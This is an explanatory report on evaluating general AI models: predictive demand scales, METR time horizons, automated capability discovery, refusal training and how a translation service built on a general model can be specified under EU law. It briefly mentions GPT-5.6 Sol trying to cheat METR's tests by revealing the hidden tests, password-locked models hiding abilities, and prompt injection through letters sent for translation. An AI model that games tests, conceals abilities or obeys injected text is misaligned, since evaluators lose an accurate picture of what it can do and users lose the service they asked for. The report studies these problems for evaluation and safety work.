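Even a thorough test of one task reveals little about performance on tasks that nobody tested. A supplier might try to cover those tasks with a few general measures of ability instead of testing a longer list. Employers use school exams this way when they expect an applicant with good marks in mathematics and French to manage sums and letters that were not in the exams. General measures work only if performance on some tasks predicts performance on others. Researchers can check this by fitting a measure to results on some tasks and using it to predict results on the rest.

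### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 scales that apply to any question in text. Eleven cover mental demands such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the ratings five people had agreed on, so the researchers had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

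They then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions, and Llama-3.1-405B's ability was 4.3. Its average score on those questions was 62%. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because it depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of questions at that level.

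Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each language model to predict whether the language model would answer a given question correctly. Its inputs were the question's 18 ratings and the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. They compared it with two other predictors, one that used a numerical summary of the question's words and one that was a fine-tuned language model. The figures below are the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor that guessed at random would score 0.5.

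| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of the fitting | Benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings kept most of their predictive value on unfamiliar material, while the summary of the words lost all of it. On left-out benchmarks, the predicted probabilities also differed from the real success rates by only about four percentage points on average. A buyer could therefore rely more on the forecast for a large batch of questions than on the forecast for any single question.

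Predictions worsened most for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on left-out benchmarks, partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough to make o1 fail. Today's models are far stronger, so the scales would need higher levels, which Zhou and colleagues propose to add. The left-out tasks also came from existing benchmarks, and performance on users' more unusual tasks may be harder to predict. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a large one, so running the tests needn't be expensive.

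### Two abilities and an unlisted task

Suppose a historian wants a model to turn a medieval abbey's accounts, kept in old measures of grain and coin, into yearly totals. No benchmark contains this task. A rater gives it a 3 for quantitative reasoning and a 4 for knowledge of history. The model's abilities on those scales are 4.5 and 3.2. If its success rate falls with demand along the usual S-shaped curve, its chance of meeting each demand might be

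chance = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.5 × (ability − demand)</sup>)

The numbers here are invented, including the 1.5, which sets how steep the curve is. The model has a 90% chance of getting the arithmetic right and a 23% chance of knowing enough history. If it needs both and the two are independent, it succeeds about 21% of the time. A second model with an ability of 3.85 on both scales would get the same overall score, because its average ability is the same, but it would succeed about 35% of the time.

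The example also shows why the model is likely to fail, which a list of benchmark scores would not. Knowing this, the historian could check how the model reads the old measures and let the model do the sums.

### A few factors behind many benchmarks

An earlier approach got its measures from the scores themselves. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto collected benchmark results for about 100 public models. They looked for a few numbers per model, called factors, that would reproduce most of its scores:

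score of model m on benchmark b ≈ average for b + w<sub>b1</sub> f<sub>m1</sub> + w<sub>b2</sub> f<sub>m2</sub> + w<sub>b3</sub> f<sub>m3</sub>

The factors f are properties of the model, and the weights w show how much each benchmark depends on them. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others, so the first factor worked as a measure of general ability. Ruan and colleagues could use weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, including some that required acting as an agent.

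This method predicts how a new model will do on a known task. For a new task, someone first has to run several models on it to learn how scores depend on the factors. Zhou's method needs only a description of the task's demands, so it is better suited to unlisted tasks.

Factors can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A high rank doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

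### Measuring tasks in hours

METR's time horizon uses one scale, the time a task takes a human expert. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

When the task length t equals the model's horizon h, the chance of success is 50%. A larger k makes success fall off faster as tasks get longer. With k = 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks and 98% of one-hour tasks. The hours measure difficulty, and the model usually works much faster than a person.

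Horizons have grown very quickly. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

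A time horizon predicts average performance much better than it predicts performance on single tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only the length of a new task in that range could have predicted whether GPT-5 would succeed little better than chance.

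The longest tasks are also the hardest to measure. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks. Cheating is another problem. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) detected and scored the model's attempts to cheat, such as submitting code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

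Most of METR's original tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, have a clear goal and can be marked automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update included some tasks that need more judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon in software is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a week of a different kind of work.

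### Searching for the unlisted tasks

Evaluators can try to find unlisted tasks instead of predicting results on them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist received a sample of earlier tasks and wrote a new type of task in code, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discarded ideas too close to existing ones. The subject then attempted the task several times, and the software recorded a capability if the subject consistently succeeded or a weakness if it consistently failed.

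With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on very difficult tasks.

At the end of the run, about 20% of the scientist's proposals still counted as new. This only weakly supports the argument that a list would never be complete, because a language model judged what was new and a new task need not require a new ability. When Lu and colleagues repeated the search with different random starts, they ended up with similar collections. The search may have covered most of what GPT-4o could do, or the scientist may have kept proposing the same kinds of task. Repeating the search would not find a dangerous task that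 the scientist cannot come up with.

The two approaches would work well together. Evaluators could rate each invented task on Zhou's scales, predict the result, and only then test the subject. A task adds little to a specification if the ratings predict its result well. Wrong predictions deserve closer study, and many of the same kind would suggest that a scale is missing.

### An inner and an outer limit

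A prediction gives a likely result, but a safety reviewer wants to know the limits of what a system can do. In *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), Yi Liu, a student at the University of Science and Technology of China, proposed a way to calculate these limits for tasks outside the test. The paper places what a system can really do between an inner limit, based on behaviour evaluators have already got from it, and an outer limit, based on tests of the best it can do.

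Suppose a system sorts letters into complaints and invoices. Evaluators know one setup that gets 90% of complaints and 40% of invoices right, and another that gets 50% and 80%. They also know from separate tests that no setup within the budget gets more than 92% of complaints or 84% of invoices right. Nobody has tested the system on a new job with equal numbers of each, but either known setup would score 65% on it, so the best possible score is at least 65%. It is at most 88%, the average of 92% and 84%. A further test on an even mixture would narrow this range.

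Liu proves that this works for any new job made up of the same situations and the same possible actions. If the two limits are a distance δ apart, the uncertainty about the lowest achievable loss is at most

L × √a × δ

where L is the largest possible loss on the job and a is the number of actions.

The number of tests grows very quickly. For ten situations with two possible actions each, Liu's theorem guarantees an outer limit within 0.1 of the truth only after more than 10<sup>22</sup> tests. A better method might need fewer, but Liu also proves that the minimum rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. A more basic weakness of the outer limit is that evaluators have to find nearly the best result the system could achieve on each test, and they can seldom be sure they have done so even for one chosen task.

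Liu also proves a limit on what tests can establish about open-ended use. If the 100 most common situations make up 90% of what users do, an evaluator's description of the system can still be wrong by 5% on average in the worst case after 100 perfect tests, which is half of the untested 10%. If no situation ever comes up twice, any finite number of tests leaves the worst-case error at 50%, the same as with no tests.

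General measures are still possible, because the theorem's worst case is a system whose behaviour in one situation gives no information about its behaviour in any other. If language models were like that, Zhou's ratings could not have predicted results on left-out benchmarks. But the theorem does prove that testing alone can't justify a claim about untested tasks. Such a claim also needs an assumption, supported by experiments, about which tasks resemble each other.

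### Failures on easy questions

Most of these measures assume that a model that can do hard tasks can also do easier ones of the same kind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People usually needed about a minute per question. The researchers gave 18 models several tries at every question and calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row:

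| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Long runs of correct answers are hard for both people and models. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. The people in the study, working without tools, got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' scores on one try.

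The pattern of errors is a bigger problem for prediction than their number. If a model lacked the ability that a group of questions tests, it should fail several questions in the group. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one question. Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% was barely above the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions had been unrelated. Difficulty for humans didn't predict failures either, since models did slightly worse on questions that all four human testers solved than on those that one tester missed.

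However, different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Something about that variant must make it hard for models, though people don't notice it. Zhou's rubrics describe demands in human terms, so they would probably give all four variants the same ratings, but a scale built from models' errors might separate them.

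Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their results don't show how common such surprises are in ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which Zhou's text-only scales don't cover. The study is still a reason not to assume that a model that can do hard tasks will reliably do easy ones. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long software tasks, but on questions that take a person a minute, it got all 16 answers right only 83% of the time.

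Predictions can also fail when a new kind of model appears. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether easy questions can still reveal differences between models that answer all of them correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions, including the working, and estimated how capable each model was. The researchers checked these estimates against results on harder questions. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one.

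The judge did badly in early 2025, after developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. Calibrated on older models, it greatly underestimated the new ones in mathematics. The squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the others. Hiding the reasoning from the judge removed only about half of the error. Underestimating a model is the dangerous error for a safety reviewer, who could not have foreseen it from the earlier results.

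### Does a profile survive a prompt that teaches?

Evaluators usually fit these measures to a model's results with standard prompts. A user's prompt can change the result in at least two ways, which differ in how well a profile can account for them.

Some prompts make the task easier. If the historian pastes in a glossary of medieval measures, a rater who reads the whole prompt might lower the demand for historical knowledge from 4 to 1. The model's abilities stay the same, but the formula's predicted chance of success rises from 21% to 87%. The demand for attention may also rise, because the model has more to read. A profile could account for manuals if evaluators rated each task together with its documents. Zhou's results don't show whether this would work, because they don't compare the same questions with and without a document that teaches the relevant material.

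Other prompts change how the model works. Adding "Let's think step by step" greatly raised text-davinci-002's score on arithmetic problems, though it made the problems no easier by human standards. In Zhou's terms, the sentence raised the model's ability, so a profile fitted without it would have been far too low. Ruan and colleagues predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models from its measured effect on weaker ones, so their method could not have predicted the effect of a sentence that nobody had tried.

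Liu's limits depend on the prompt in a similar way. They still hold if the system reasons more or searches better, as long as it has the same information and tools. If two patients have identical records but need opposite treatments, more reasoning can't raise a system's accuracy on the pair above 50%. Adding one test result to the prompt can raise it to 100%. An outer limit measured without the test result doesn't apply to a user who has it.

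The most promising reply is to measure learning itself. One of Zhou's scales covers forming new concepts and working out rules from examples. If a model's level on that scale predicted how well it uses unfamiliar manuals, a supplier could specify how well the model learns without listing what users might teach it. CL-bench suggests that one number wouldn't be enough, because models were better at applying a rule stated in the prompt than at finding one in data.

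Researchers could test this directly with existing material. They could fit profiles to agents' results on ordinary tasks, rate the tasks in *SkillsBench* with and without their skill files, and predict both success rates before looking at the results. A useful profile would have to predict where the files helped and where they made agents do worse.

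## Can a service built on a general model still be specified?

Suppose the company that translates English business letters into French rebuilds its service on a general-purpose model. Its software puts a fixed instruction, "Translate the following letter into French", before each letter and returns whatever the model writes. Drexler had this kind of arrangement in mind when he argued that one general model can fill many specialised roles. The company can still make the same promises about length, speed and errors, and a tester can check them with a sample of letters.

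### The letter is part of the prompt

The model receives the instruction and the letter as one sequence of tokens. Business letters often contain requests, such as "Please confirm the delivery date by Friday". The right output is the same request in French, but a model trained to follow instructions might reply to it instead. A user reported in *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) that Google Translate sometimes answered a question instead of translating it, though some readers couldn't reproduce this.

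Customers therefore write most of the prompt, even though the company wrote the instruction. The longest letter the service accepts is 2,000 words, or about 2,600 tokens, which is more than GPT-3's context window. A letter that long could hold dozens of worked examples of some other task. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>13,000</sup> possible inputs of that length, and the fixed instruction rules out none of them.

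The claim that a service translates business letters accurately concerns its intended output, while the claim that it can only translate concerns everything the model might do with any text a customer submits. If a tester submits 300 ordinary letters and gets 300 translations, the service's failure rate on such letters is probably below 1%, but the test is weak evidence about text written to get a different result. The tester also needs a suitable scoring method. Counting the words an output shares with a reference translation can miss cases where the model answers a question instead of translating it, because an answer often repeats most of the words in the question.

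Software outside the model can guarantee some limits. If the service gives the model no tools, the model can't send an email or open a website, whatever the letter contains. The software can also cut off the output after 3,000 words. Checking that the output is a faithful translation of the letter would be more valuable. A customer could then use the service to read a dangerous document in another language, but not to get instructions that the document lacked. However, the checker would probably be another language model reading the same text, and it would make its own mistakes.

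### Training the model to refuse

The company could also try to narrow the model itself. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested ways to make a model do a few permitted tasks and refuse everything else. In one experiment, they permitted Mistral-7B-Instruct to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the tone of reviews. They trained it to refuse mathematics problems and tasks that involved working out the result of a described function. Then they also tested it on general questions and requests, which they had left out of the training:

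| Method | Refused mathematics and function tasks | Refused other forbidden requests | Wrongly refused permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Separate classifier | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that changes the numbers the model computes when it processes a forbidden request, so that its normal answer breaks down. The classifier is a small additional network that uses those numbers to allow or block the request.

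Although the fine-tuned model also had the instruction in its prompt, on average it refused fewer of the unfamiliar requests than the model that had only the instruction. It had apparently learned to refuse two kinds of task rather than everything outside its job. When Yunis and colleagues instead permitted the mathematics and function tasks and trained the model to refuse the six language tasks, it refused 52% of the unfamiliar requests. They also found that fine-tuning worked much better when the training covered more kinds of forbidden request. But someone has to think of those kinds in advance, which is the same problem that makes a list of capabilities incomplete.

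Circuit breakers also held up better than fine-tuning against deliberate attempts to get around them. Yunis and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning changed the model's internal numbers only near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. The models tested were small, and stronger ones may generalise a refusal better. Even so, a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, as the experiments with password-locked models showed.

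### Fine-tuning on translation alone

Fine-tuning a model only on translations might weaken its other skills instead of hiding them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, on a million translations between Spanish and English. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score, and general ability with eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They also tested whether the model followed instructions about the translation, such as using a formal tone, changing a person's grammatical gender or keeping the text short.

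Their aim was to preserve the model's skills, so they tried several ways to prevent losses. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to other tasks:

training loss = translation loss + λ Σ F<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

Here θ<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup> is the original value of weight i, θ<sub>i</sub> is its new value, F<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the weight matters to general tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method mixes examples of the translation instructions into the training data.

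| Version of the model | Translation quality | General tests | Obeying translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| With the penalty | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| With examples of instructions, worded as in the test | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| With examples of instructions, worded differently | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

After a million translations, the model kept about five-sixths of its original score on the general tests, though guessing on multiple-choice questions contributes to both the original and later scores. It lost more than half of its score for obeying translation instructions. This is nearly the opposite of what the company wants. A customer who asks for a formal letter may get an informal one, while a safety reviewer still has to worry about the model's knowledge and programming skills.

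The Scholz team proposes that translation training keeps changing the weights the model uses on translation prompts, including those that control tone and length, but largely leaves alone the weights it uses for mathematics or programming. They didn't track individual weights, so this remains a hypothesis. The last two rows of the table suggest that the model partly learned particular wordings from the added examples. A supplier who tested only those wordings would greatly overestimate how well the service follows customers' instructions.

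Larger models show similar losses. *The Fine-Tuning Paradox* (2024) studied models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on translations improved their general translation quality but made them worse at controlling formality, using examples to translate technical text, and translating whole documents. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), such losses appear with only 18,000 training examples and grow with more. Mixing in ordinary text in a single language helped preserve these abilities.

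If narrow training stops a model from learning from its prompt, customers can't teach it new tasks, so a safety reviewer might see this loss as useful. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* (2023) found that fine-tuned translation models did worse with five examples in the prompt than with none. The drop was larger in specialised fields, where examples should help most. This suggests that fine-tuning had weakened in-context learning, although the models may have done worse only because the prompt was laid out differently from their training data.

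In-context learning can also fade during a network's original training. Singh and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to label items, always with a relevant labelled example in the context. The networks first learned to use the example. With much longer training, they gradually switched to answers stored in their weights, even though using the example would still have solved every training problem. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability had looked permanent.

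The training loss kept falling while in-context learning disappeared, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't have noticed. Longer training doesn't always have this effect. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, it made networks more specialised when they had few training tasks, but better at new tasks when they had many. Current language models train on extremely varied text and still learn a great deal from their prompts. A company that relied on in-context learning fading would have to test for it directly, by putting new rules and examples in the letters. Even if the model could no longer learn a new rule, it might still answer questions from what it had learned in training.

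### Smaller models and shorter letters

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, here its translations. How much this narrows the service depends on what the small model could do beforehand. If it was already a general-purpose model, it probably keeps some general skills. When Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on a million translations from Amharic, its general score fell from 44.9 to 38.6, while its translation score rose from 45.6 to 71.5. They used ordinary fine-tuning rather than distillation, but the translation data were just as narrow.

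The case for a ceiling is stronger for a small network that starts with random weights and trains only on translations. Its training data would pair questions with their French versions and never with answers, so it would have little opportunity to learn to answer them. The small transformers in earlier experiments behaved similarly, fitting the nearest kind of function they had learned when given an unfamiliar one, but this evidence is indirect. The company would also have to remove from the training data any cases where the larger model had answered a letter instead of translating it, or the small model would learn to do the same. The small model would also lack much of what makes a general model attractive, such as the ability to follow a customer's instructions about tone.

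Limiting the length of the input is a simpler way to restrict what customers can teach the model. Models solved almost none of the CL-bench tasks without the long documents that came with them. A service that accepts one sentence at a time would exclude such documents, as long as it keeps no memory between requests. But a length limit doesn't exclude questions that the model can answer from its weights, and a prompt like "Let's think step by step" would still fit.

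Short inputs also make translations worse. In "The contract is ready. It will arrive tomorrow", the French word for "it" depends on the gender of the word for "contract". A model given only the second sentence has to guess. The company could include a few earlier sentences in the input, but that would give customers more space for other material.

### What the EU asks for instead of a list

European law treats the model and the service differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and doesn't require anyone to list those tasks. An AI system has an intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse. The translation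 service could therefore have a narrow purpose while the model inside it remained general-purpose. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but didn't change the definition of a general-purpose model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model can fall outside this definition if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that can competently do little except transcribe speech. Such a model isn't general-purpose, even if training it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, the amount the guidelines use as a sign of generality. A translator trained from scratch might fall outside the definition for the same reason, but adding a translation instruction to a general model wouldn't change the range of tasks the model can do. The European Commission's *General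 FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. It asks for three main things in place of a complete list:

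- **Elicitation.** Developers should use the best available methods to bring out a model's abilities, including better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and more computing time. They should at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, as well as the software and tools that its ordinary users are likely to have.
- **Capability thresholds.** For each of the main risks, developers should define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They should leave a safety margin for abilities that tests missed and for later improvements.
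- **Open-ended testing.** Developers should also look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do.

The code also asks developers to describe how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. A model that follows this specification of intended behaviour perfectly may still have abilities the specification doesn't mention. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", which would cover in-context learning.

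These requirements leave developers a lot of discretion. The code doesn't specify how large a safety margin should be, and it often requires only what is "appropriate". Under the July 2026 amendments, following a code creates no legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. But regulators have ways to check compliance. According to European Commission (2026) guidance, the Commission's enforcement powers over the most advanced models date from 2 August 2026, and another Commission regulation covers how it can get access to models for its own evaluations.

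Safety frameworks follow a similar pattern. A framework text on METR's website (2025) defines risk tiers by capability, describes the protections needed at each tier and estimates when models might reach higher ones. OpenAI's highest tier for hacking, for example, specifies a dangerous result and leaves testers to search for the prompts that might produce it. Companies differ in what they disclose about that search. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with what eight AI companies had reported, such as whether they varied the computing time in their tests.

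### Three ways to specify the service

The company could describe its translation service with a list of tasks, a set of tested upper limits or an account of this one deployment with its conditions fixed:

| Form | Example | What it assures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tasks | At most one serious error in fifty business letters | A minimum standard on letters like those tested | Anything else the model can do |
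| Tested upper limits | Until 1 March, a customer without security training who spends up to $10,000 has less than a 5% chance of using the model to take over a network like the one in the test | A ceiling on one danger, for stated users, a stated budget and a stated period | Dangers nobody tested, and better methods found later |
| Description of one deployment | This version of the model, with this instruction, a 2,000-word limit, no tools, no memory and a check on the output | Limits that ordinary software enforces, and test results under those conditions | Unusual letters, failures of the check, and other uses of the model |

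A law firm that only wants its letters translated may need little more than the list. A safety reviewer needs the other two forms, and an upper limit on the model can supply part of the service's specification. If testers have good evidence that customers are unlikely to carry out a certain attack with the model within a given budget and period, the same limit covers a translation service that gives customers no more than that budget during that period. The limit no longer applies if the service adds something the testers left out, such as a web browser or a collection of technical documents.

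Where testers can't find a reassuring upper limit on the model's capabilities, the reviewer has to rely on the conditions of the deployment. Some of these are easy to check, such as the absence of tools. Others depend on how well a model recognises forbidden requests, and the tests by Yunis and colleagues suggest that it can miss requests nobody included in training. The company should therefore keep testing the complete service with unusual inputs, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the instruction or the surrounding software.

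A deployment description also applies only while the company controls the deployment. If people can download the model's weights, they can run the model without the translation instruction, the word limit or the output check. The description would still be useful to the company's own customers, but a reviewer who wanted to know what other people could do with the model would need upper limits tested on the model itself.
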